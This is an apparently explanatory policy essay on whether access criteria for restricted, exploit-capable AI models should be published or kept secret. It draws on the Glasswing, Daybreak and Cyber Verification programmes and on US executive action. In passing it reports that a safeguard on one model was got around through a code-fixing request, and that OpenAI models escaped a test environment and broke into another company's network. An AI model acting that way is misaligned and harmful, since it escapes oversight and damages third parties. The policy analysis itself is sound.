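# Publishing the access criteria for dual-use AI: does it help adversaries more than secret vetting?

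## Restricted AI models and the rules for getting access to them

Some AI models can now find software flaws and write code to exploit them better than all but the most skilled human specialists. This ability is useful both to companies repairing their own systems and to criminals breaking into them, so the developers of the strongest models, chiefly the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, withhold it from the general public and run access programmes. People and organisations apply, and those that pass checks receive either a model that the public cannot use or a public model with fewer refusals. The US government has begun to take part in choosing who gets access. Some of the access rules are public and others are secret. It is not obvious which arrangement is safer, because both honest applicants and impostors can use published rules to prepare.

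A jump in capability prompted the programmes. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave it to a selected group of organisations. By June, that group had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Attackers could also use each of these flaws until someone patches it.

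### One skill, two uses

A dual-use capability can be used for both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a critical flaw that React's developers disclosed in December 2025. The flaw was in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. An engineer who has installed the patch asks a model for a "proof of concept", a working exploit, to test the patch on the company's own test server. An intruder asks the model to use the same exploit to run a command on somebody else's live site. Once the exploit exists, aiming it at a different address takes hardly any more skill.

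OpenAI tested its models on both kinds of request. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write the exploit and offered harmless substitutes, such as a tool that checks which version of the software a server is running. The same model, set up for vetted users, wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group, built the live attack and showed that it worked on a local test server.

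Even a request for help breaking into a system may be innocent. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. The wording of a request doesn't show whether the system's owner has given permission, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same point about a phrase as plain as "find vulnerabilities in my code". To tell the two cases apart, an AI developer has to know something about the person asking.

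### How developers restrict a model

The bluntest method is to withhold the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. For models on general release, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with stealing passwords. They also add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the traffic for signs of misuse and can cut an answer short.

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the IT-security blogger van de Meer (2026) described running into the second layer during a working session. A classifier labeled the request "cyber", Claude Opus 5.5 stopped partway through its answer, and an older, weaker model took over. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious.

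Access tiers relax these layers for people the developer has vetted. Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, but approved security professionals can apply for one of three levels of reduced restrictions, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Restricted and public products are sometimes closely related. Claude Fable 5, for example, made the Mythos model public with its dual-use cyber work blocked, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The same post describes another option, in which customers don't interact with the model and receive only a finished product, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model.

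The effect of an access tier depends on which safeguard it removes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together, bypassing a login and gaining higher privileges on a machine. The public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. The same model completed 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, the lower tier for vetted users, which removes the outer screening. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in the upper tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the screening made almost no difference to these requests because the trained refusals were still in place, and OpenAI had to train a separate model to get past them. The test covers only the offensive end of security work, and OpenAI still recommends Blue to most defenders, but anyone seeking help with offensive tasks like these would gain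 little without access to Red.

### Five things a programme can disclose or hide

"Publishing the criteria" covers five things, each of which a programme can publish or withhold separately. The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has examples of most of them.

- Eligibility criteria are the stated conditions an applicant must meet, such as type of organisation, credentials or account security. Anthropic publishes, for instance, that only organisations can apply for its two upper tiers.
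- The evidence accepted is whatever counts as proof that an applicant meets a condition. Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually too little.
- Verification checks are what the vetter does to test the application, including the signals it looks for and the sources it consults. They include "know your customer" and "know your business" checks (KYC and KYB), which confirm the identity of a person or a company. Anthropic discloses that it may ask for a live selfie to go with a photo ID. Its help page does not list the signals that would make a reviewer suspicious.
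- The names of those admitted can be public, secret or a mixture. Anthropic named 11 outside partners when it launched Project Glasswing, but declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).
- Reasons for decisions are what a rejected applicant learns about the rejection. Anthropic promises an email with a decision or a request for more information, and allows a new application after seven days. It does not promise an explanation.

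Opaque vetting withholds the criteria, the checks and the reasons from both applicants and the public. Partial disclosure publishes the eligibility criteria but withholds some or all of the checks, as Anthropic's programme does. As of June 2026, the US government had published less about who would qualify under its own plans. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, provides for "trusted partners", organisations that would get early access to the most capable models, but does not state who qualifies. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that those criteria had yet to be developed.

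The five items are separate decisions, but disclosing one can reveal information about another. A long enough list of admitted organisations lets a reader guess the criteria, and a frank rejection letter reveals one of the checks. An applicant can also work out a hidden rule from yes-or-no decisions alone by applying repeatedly and changing one detail each time, which is known as probing. Once an adversary knows the rule, however they learned it, they can game it, which means meeting the letter of the rule without being the kind of applicant it is meant to admit.

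### Who might try to get in

How much a published rule helps an adversary depends a good deal on the adversary. Three types differ in budget and patience.

A criminal group wants a return on its money. The sums at stake are large. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it admits the cost is hard to estimate. Such a group can afford forged papers or a front company (a business used to hide who is really applying), but it will weigh the expense against the alternatives. If an application takes months, or the developer is likely to close the account within days, the group has good reason to look for another model.

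A state intelligence service has far more money than a criminal group and can wait for years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies ... access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*, describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents against roughly 30 targets, with the AI handling most of the tactical work. Such a service could found a security firm, let it do honest business and collect genuine certificates. Among other conditions, Anthropic requires smaller testing firms to have a business registration at least a year old. This rule would hinder a criminal group in a hurry much more than a service that already maintains such companies. States can also try to build or steal a comparable model, so a refusal may delay them more than it stops them.

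Hobbyists and insiders have little money to spend. Hobbyists act out of curiosity or for reputation and may give up at the first tedious form. But they have real names and often clean records, so an identity check will find nothing wrong. An insider works for an organisation that has already passed vetting, so publishing the criteria gives this person almost nothing.

### The two errors of vetting

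Vetting can fail by admitting an adversary or by excluding a defender. With checks of a given quality, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 genuine defenders and 10 adversaries apply. A check that stops nine of the adversaries and wrongly turns away 5% of the defenders admits one adversary and excludes 50 defenders. A check strict enough to stop all ten adversaries might turn away 15% of the defenders, or 150. The same problem arises whenever honest applicants far outnumber adversaries. Whether excluding 100 more defenders to keep out one adversary is justified depends on whether that adversary is a bored student or a foreign intelligence service.

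The second error is already common for single requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, while the developers try to keep the same abilities from malicious hackers. OpenAI concedes that such restrictions have long created friction for good-faith work. The people running a programme probably see much more of the second error than of the first, because defenders complain about the friction while adversaries who get through keep quiet.

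Publishing the rules should reduce the exclusion of defenders, who can prepare a proper application or see in advance that they do not qualify. It may also let in more adversaries. The dispute is about how large each effect is.

### Differential access

These programmes follow a strategy that policy researchers had named "differential access" by June 2025. It means shaping who can use a dangerous capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The researchers proposed three degrees of strictness. Developers should promote weak capabilities widely, even by open release, and manage access to stronger ones, with tiers for different kinds of user. They should deny access by default to the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that gives a small criminal gang the powers of a state, and admit only a select few users. Project Glasswing began close to the strictest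 approach, while the tiered programmes from later in 2026 use managed access.

The choice of defenders then depends on two measures. Maturity is how well an organisation protects itself and how readily it can use the tools. Criticality is how much else depends on it. The maker of a major operating system scores high on both. A water utility is critical but often has no specialist staff. An independent researcher may be highly skilled and find flaws whose repair protects everyone, but few services would fail if the researcher stopped working. A rule written for the operating system maker will tend to exclude the utility and the researcher.

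The strategy can also backfire if adversaries obtain similar abilities from openly released models, by theft or from their own laboratories, because defenders left out of a programme must then resist stronger attacks using their old tools. Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), observed that access to models has become a source of competitive advantage among security companies, which gives developers a say in which companies have that advantage. The 2025 proposal allowed for an independent body to do the vetting, partly because an applicant may be the developer's competitor.

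Any head start that restricted access gives defenders is temporary. Anthropic describes Glasswing as a window for repairing software before similar models reach malicious actors, and OpenAI writes that the window is narrowing. Even defenders who are eventually approved therefore lose some of that time while they wait. Anthropic aims to decide applications to its middle tier within two weeks, but warns that high demand is making those reviews take longer.

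### Timeline of 2026

- 5 February: OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that offers verified users fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work.
- 7 April: Anthropic launches Project Glasswing and gives Claude Mythos Preview to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework for government access to the most capable models and for choosing trusted partners.
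- 10 August: OpenAI divides access under its Daybreak programme into two tiers, Blue and Red, and introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber.
- 6 October: Anthropic reopens its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.

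## The case for publishing access criteria

Companies that run critical networks, civil-society groups and members of Congress have all called for published access criteria. The companies want to know how to qualify for access, and the civil-society groups want to stop officials from handing out a powerful tool as a favour. Many of these advocates also argue on security grounds that anyone who picks defenders in private will miss some that everybody depends on.

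### Responsible Advanced Access

Vaibhav Garg, Elizabeth Chernow, Jayati Dev and Noopur Davis made the companies' case in a 2026 paper for Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, an American think tank. They accept that developers have broad discretion over their own products. But a developer that decides alone who gets early access to a flaw-finding model also decides which industries can fix their flaws first, and the four authors see three risks in leaving that decision private.

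They put the risk of gaps in coverage first. Telephone networks, power grids, factories and banks all run on different software and hardware, and no single company knows what all of them use. A developer that relies on its own knowledge to choose who gets access may therefore overlook whole industries, which stay exposed until similar models become widely available. They also expect mistrust, because an organisation that the developer passed over has to guess whether it seemed too risky, seemed irrelevant or lacked the right contacts, while a competitor with access gains a commercial advantage. Finally, they want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they argue that handing out the models piecemeal, without coordination, can produce findings faster than defenders can deal with them.

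Their remedy, which they call Responsible Advanced Access, is a public framework that answers five questions:

1. Who is eligible? The authors would admit organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology is likely to yield useful findings. Applicants should be able to see the criteria and the application process.
2. What must participants do? They would have to keep the model secure, test in a structured way, share what they learn promptly and coordinate with others in their industry.
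3. In what order do organisations get access? The authors want phases, so that the first group can sort its findings and start repairs before the next group joins.
4. Who coordinates? They suggest existing bodies, such as the councils that already represent each critical industry, or NSTAC, a committee through which telecommunications companies advise the government on national security.
5. Who defines the rules? Here the authors list what the rules should contain, including terms of use, thresholds for misuse and consequences fixed in advance. They call for a public debate about the rules but do not name the body that would write them.

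Garg and colleagues would make "the rules of the system visible" and keep sensitive technical details private. This distinction is easy to apply to an eligibility condition, which is a rule, or an unpatched flaw, which is a technical detail. It is much harder to apply to the checks a vetter uses to catch forged applications, and Garg and colleagues do not say which category these fall into. Their thresholds for misuse raise a similar problem. An honest penetration tester needs to know what will get an account closed, but a dishonest user who knows the threshold can stay just below it.

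All four authors work for Comcast, an American cable and media company that could itself apply for this kind of access. An eligibility rule built around critical infrastructure would suit Comcast, as would a coordinating role for NSTAC, where Garg has led a working group. These interests are a reason to be wary of the particular criteria the authors favour, but a weaker reason to discount their call for publication, since Comcast's competitors could read published criteria too.

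### The dispute over the White House framework

In August 2026 the same complaint arose about the government. The White House had finished its framework for reviewing the most capable models before release and presented it to a group of large AI companies. The administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), and the public did not know which organisations were on the list of trusted partners.

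De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposed a test for whatever the White House had written. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out what triggers a review of a model, how long the review can last, who gets access and by what criteria, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public will learn. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, thinks the question about access has had the least attention and may matter most. Roughly 100 organisations had access at the time, with no published criteria. A large company can negotiate access, but De Mooy doubts that researchers, smaller firms and civil-society groups could. De Mooy concedes that some technical detail should stay classified, and cites export control, where the government has long published its thresholds but kept its assessment methods secret.

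De Mooy calls for more than published criteria so that developers can contest decisions. A developer cannot challenge a decision it does not understand, so De Mooy wants the government to give written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and to allow an appeal to a different authority. De Mooy had developers in mind, but a rejected applicant for access is in much the same position.

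Adam Conner worries more about the motives of the people who decide who gets access. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee. Under secret rules, nobody outside would know. Conner thinks the risk of retaliation is just as real. The administration has been fighting in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and in June it used export controls to force the company's strongest models offline. Conner grants that the action in June may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But outsiders who cannot see the rules cannot tell a legitimate restriction from a vindictive one.

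Published criteria would not remove that danger by themselves, because an official who interprets a phrase like "critical to national security" can still favour a friend. But publication gives a rejected applicant a standard to judge the decision by, and Conner therefore asks Congress for judicial review and a possible congressional override as well as mandatory disclosure.

Five senators made a security argument in a letter to the administration on 3 August, writing that "Clear standards will strengthen, not weaken, national security" (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They reason that customers who can't predict whether they will keep access to an American model will plan around the uncertainty, perhaps by adopting a Chinese one. They point to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The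 victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because refusals by American models got in the way. The incident is poor evidence for publishing criteria, because OpenAI had been taking applications for vetted access since February. A public route existed, and the company still lacked the tool when it needed it.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to release the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, describes as conservative-leaning. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the signatories concede that there may be good reasons to withhold some portions, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.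 They also object that a framework known only to the largest AI companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, an argument Stan (2026) took up in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, as Allen (2026) reported in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

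### Security apart from fairness

Favouritism, market power and a lack of accountability would be reasons to publish the criteria even if publication made everyone slightly less safe. Someone who cares only about keeping attackers out could accept all of Conner and the coalition's arguments about fairness and still prefer secrecy. To persuade that person, advocates of publication have to show that hidden criteria weaken defence.

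Secret vetting does harm most directly by leaving out essential defenders. A vetter that relies on its own contacts and its own idea of what matters will overlook some of them. If a regional power company can read the criteria, it can apply for access or object that the criteria have missed companies like it. The two complaints overlap in Conner's example, where the party that didn't get the model would have lost an advantage in the campaign and its systems would also be easier to break into.

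Hidden criteria may also deter the applicants a programme most wants. Applying takes staff time, and a small water utility has little to spare for an application that may be hopeless, while a foreign intelligence service with long-term funding will apply regardless. If this is right, secrecy selects partly for persistence rather than suitability. But none of these advocates offers a count of the organisations that stayed away, so the size of the effect is unknown.

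Bad criteria can also last longer when outsiders can't read them. A vetter might rely on a certificate that is easy to buy, or demand one that a competent independent researcher never needed. Outsiders who see the rule can point out such mistakes. Cryptographers have a similar idea in Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. But adversaries can read the same rule and may find its weakness first. Publication helps only if the vetter listens to criticism and fixes the rule quickly.

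Being left out harms a defender more when there is no good alternative. In 2026 there was no close substitute for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing. External researchers had to use public models. GLM-5.2, one of the two most capable Chinese models, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that both of those Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. A defender outside the programme therefore could not get an equally capable model from another supplier.

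### Who was missing from Project Glasswing

Glasswing is the best test of the claim about coverage, because Anthropic chose the first participants privately and then enlarged the group. In June it expanded from about 50 partners to about 200, adding organisations from over 15 countries, and acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented at first. It described only loosely what the partners had in common, saying that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic and that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that standard, many power and communications companies were obvious candidates from the start.

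Organisations admitted in June had waited about eight weeks for access. Anthropic predicted that month that other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the whole head start, counted from April, would be roughly 8 to 14 months. They had therefore missed between a seventh and a quarter of it.

The most surprising absence was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves. It had no access in April, though the National Security Agency did, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA got full access about two months after the launch, and even then the White House had not set clear parameters for using the model, as Defense One reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Hidden criteria were probably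 not to blame, because Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model and the agency knew what it was missing. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff, though Axios could not establish whether the turmoil there explained the delay.

Banks had a similar complaint. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic named as a partner at launch, although Citigroup also had access. Some of the banks left out questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no financial institution there with access. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quoted a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve as saying that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about getting the model.

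*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), a paper on the consequences for Africa, states that no African organisation was in the programme. It attributes the exclusion to a decision by an American company under American strategic conditions, which no African government could change, and not to any failure to apply. This explanation does not help the case for publication, because a published rule limiting access to the United States and its allies would have kept the same organisations out. With such a rule, however, African defenders would at least have known early that they had to plan without the model.

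The gaps were real and some were large, but it is less certain how many of them secrecy caused. Any group of 50 leaves nearly everyone out, and Anthropic deliberately started small because it did not yet have the safeguards for a general release. It also filled several of the worst gaps within two months without publishing its criteria. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also joined by then. The evidence that private selection misses essential defenders is stronger than the evidence that publication would have found them. At most, published criteria could plausibly have brought the correction forward, for example by letting a water industry association point out the omission in April. It is also harder to look for gaps in the enlarged group because the names of the June entrants are still secret.

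### The confidentiality terms

One Glasswing rule did change after outsiders learned of it. Partners had signed agreements that kept their findings inside the programme. If a large hospital found a flaw in software that hundreds of smaller hospitals also ran, it was not free to warn them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, used nearly this example in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, which appears in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He agreed that Anthropic should vet those who receive findings, but wanted partners to be able to share findings with other organisations they trusted.

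Anthropic lifted the restriction in May, about six weeks after the launch. Partners could now share their findings with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure norms (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). This mattered a good deal to small banks, because they depended on JPMorgan and other large partners for warnings about flaws in software they all used.

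Gottheimer's office credits the letter with the change, but Anthropic had already told its partners about the change in the days before Gottheimer released the letter, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. The company may still have received the letter, or heard the complaint from others, before then. Anthropic also disputes that a special non-disclosure agreement ever existed. It told reporters that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

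If Anthropic's account is right, it supports the case for publication. The developer and its partners had agreed on a term that suited them both, but much of the burden fell on other organisations, which could object only once they knew about it. Because the term was a condition of taking part rather than a selection criterion, publishing it gave would-be impostors nothing they could use to get in. The episode is therefore good evidence for disclosing what participants must do, but little evidence on whether to disclose how the vetter picks them.

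### The comparison with vulnerability disclosure

Garg and colleagues base much of their argument on the precedent of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In the early years of computer security, a researcher who found a flaw might post it immediately on a mailing list such as BugTraq, where attackers could read it too. Software makers sometimes denied the flaw existed or treated the person who found it as a criminal. Coordinated disclosure gradually replaced this with a known procedure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and the details come out later. Carnegie Mellon University's computer emergency team, founded in the late 1980s, did much of the early coordinating, and the international standard ISO/IEC 29147 now covers the practice.

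The authors conclude that open rules sped up the repair of flaws. They offer no measurements, but the mechanism is easy to believe. Researchers are more likely to report a flaw if they know where to send the report and don't expect to be sued for it. The procedure could also be public while the flaws stayed secret until someone had fixed them, and the authors want the same separation for access to AI models.

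The comparison with flaw reporting fails on the point that matters most for vetting, because someone who reports a flaw already knows about it. A software maker loses nothing by reading a criminal's report, and may even gain by it, so it has no need to screen out hostile people. An access programme gives applicants a new ability, and one wrong admission can do serious harm. Publishing the conditions for getting a model that writes exploits might therefore help an attacker in a way that publishing an address for flaw reports does not. The history of disclosure is decent evidence that a public process attracts people acting in good faith, but it is not evidence about whether such a process also helps people acting in bad faith.

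The models in question are also straining disclosure. More than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it announced Glasswing, according to the Office of Congressman Latta's *AI Discovered Vulnerability Coordination Letter*, which warns that flaws may be found faster than they can be checked and repaired. Anthropic agrees that checking and repair are now the bottleneck. Wider access would produce more findings, although a company that scans its own code can repair what it finds without waiting for anyone else. The authors' proposal to admit organisations in phases is therefore one of the more useful ideas they take from disclosure.

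### More applications and longer queues

Publishing access criteria has a practical drawback even if no adversary reads them. Once the criteria are public, everyone who seems to qualify can apply, and somebody has to review the applications. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing added about 150 organisations in eight weeks, and at that pace admitting 100,000 would take more than a century.

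These numbers are evidence against hand-picking of any kind, secret or public. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, which was to verify identities and admit far more people. By the time it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. The comparison with Glasswing is imperfect because OpenAI's model was less capable at finding flaws, as The Next Web observed in *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, and a developer can give more people access to a weaker tool. Still, OpenAI's programme shows that a public application route can reach many more defenders than an invitation-only one.

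Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has published criteria, yet high demand is already slowing its reviews. It is impossible to tell how much of that demand came from publishing the criteria and how much from the appeal of the models. Clear criteria should also spare reviewers some hopeless applications. Invitation-only access keeps organisations waiting too, but those that were never invited are not counted in any queue.

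The more serious worry is that a long queue could make the checks less thorough. Suppose a team has enough staff to spend an hour on each of 1,000 applications, and 4,000 arrive. It can take four times as long, which uses up the defenders' head start, or it can spend 15 minutes on each application and probably admit more impostors. Hiring more reviewers would help, if the developer can find people qualified to judge a security firm's work. Opening applications to one industry at a time, in the phases Garg and colleagues propose, would also help, though the last industries would wait longest.

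## The case for keeping vetting secret

The case for secret vetting starts from the worry that an adversary can read published criteria as easily as a water utility can, and may have more staff to act on them. Officials and companies have stated only parts of this case in public, and the rest is a reconstruction of what they might argue.

### What secrecy could protect

Suppose a programme admits security firms that have a year-old business registration, two client references and a record of reporting flaws. If it publishes these criteria, a foreign intelligence service can set up a company that meets all of them before applying. Without the published criteria, the service has to guess what the vetter values, and may spend a year building a company that gets rejected.

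For the 2026 programmes, this argument about front companies is largely a reconstruction. Officials came closest to making it when they cited "diversion", the export-control term for goods ending up with someone other than the approved buyer. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, one of its legal grounds was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

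Uncertainty can also make a failed attempt harder to recover from. A rejected front company that gets no explanation can't tell whether to fix its paperwork, wait, or shut down because the vetter has identified it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the aim of making prohibited offensive activity "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable". The passage is about the safeguards around the model, not admission, but the same reasoning applies to vetting.

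A government vetter may also have evidence it cannot reveal, such as an informant's report or an intercepted message, that a seemingly legitimate company works for a foreign intelligence service. The vetter can refuse the company without saying why, whereas an honest explanation would help the service identify the source. Secret evidence of this kind might have been involved in one real dispute. US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications provider, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The basis for their concern is not public. The need to protect sources is a good reason to withhold evidence and explanations, but a much weaker reason to hide the condition itself, because publishing a rule that excludes companies controlled by foreign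 intelligence services would not expose an informant.

Finally, a vetter can change an unpublished rule without warning the people it is meant to stop. If investigators learn that a broker is selling year-old shell companies, the vetter can start asking for three years of tax records and catch the broker's next customers. In June, for example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change a list of approved Mythos users "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Defenders get no warning of such changes either, and some may have built their work around the model.

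### Hiding the names of members

Keeping the membership list secret needs a separate argument. Someone who can't get through vetting may try to steal a member's login, bribe an employee, or break into the member's network to read its list of unpatched flaws. A public list would show that person which organisations to target. The administration did not name the participants when it launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, in July, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Anthropic also did not name the organisations it admitted to Glasswing in June. Fear of creating a target list is a plausible reason for both decisions, but this is again an inference.

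Hiding names makes most sense for small, obscure members. Membership could make a small utility or a two-person open-source project the easiest route to a restricted model. Criminals and foreign intelligence services already have strong reasons to attack JPMorgan Chase, so learning that it has Mythos changes little for them.

Keeping the names of members secret also stops outsiders from objecting to a member that should not have been admitted. The vetter can partly make up for this by showing the names privately to a government that holds relevant intelligence, as OpenAI did with its first GPT-5.6 partners. But a former employee or a competitor may know something about a company that no intelligence agency has looked into.

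### Executive Order 14409

The US government runs the fullest current example of secret vetting, under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had declined to sign an earlier version. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive difference was that the earlier version gave the government 90 days of early access to new models instead of 30.

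The text in the Federal Register sets out a sequence:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
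3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order contains no test for choosing a partner. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are among the organisations least likely to have contacts in the White House, and another section directs CISA to help them get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

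The order states that it does not impose mandatory licensing. It also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a rejected applicant could not sue based on the order alone.

### The June restrictions

The government began deciding who could use new models before its agencies had written the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

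The department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company gathered from verbal evidence that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround. It had an interest in playing down the problem, and the administration's account is that Amazon had raised the alarm and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Either way, secrecy is hard to defend in this instance, because the company that had to repair the weakness needed to know exactly what it was.

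On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the Mythos restriction. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, though Axios said it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. Bove (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

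The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the June directive.

Two White House offices asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reported. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The company also objected that such a process keeps the best tools from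 cyber defenders, among others, and should not become the long-term default.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release after further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The public got the model the next day, 13 days after the partners. An impostor among the first 20 partners would have had less than two weeks' head start, using a model with its safeguards still on. Secret criteria can protect much more when a model stays restricted for months, as Mythos has.

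### Gold Eagle and the word "voluntary"

The executive order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the findings and get patches distributed. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The order does not give the clearinghouse any role in deciding who may use a model.

That same week, however, CNBC reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would now need explicit government approval. One of its sources expected Gold Eagle to give the White House control of those decisions. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that an official denied to CNBC that the administration approves AI releases and called the companies' participation "voluntary". The claim that Gold Eagle has a role in admission therefore rests on an anonymous account that the White House disputes.

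The official's statement fits the text of the order but is harder to reconcile with events in June, when the government approved OpenAI's customers and decided which organisations could regain access to Mythos. By 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was describing the arrangement as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. A developer that saw Anthropic's models go offline had good reason to accept the next request. Even if the arrangement is voluntary for developers, a hospital that wants early access has no choice about the criteria that others apply to it.

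### The unpublished framework

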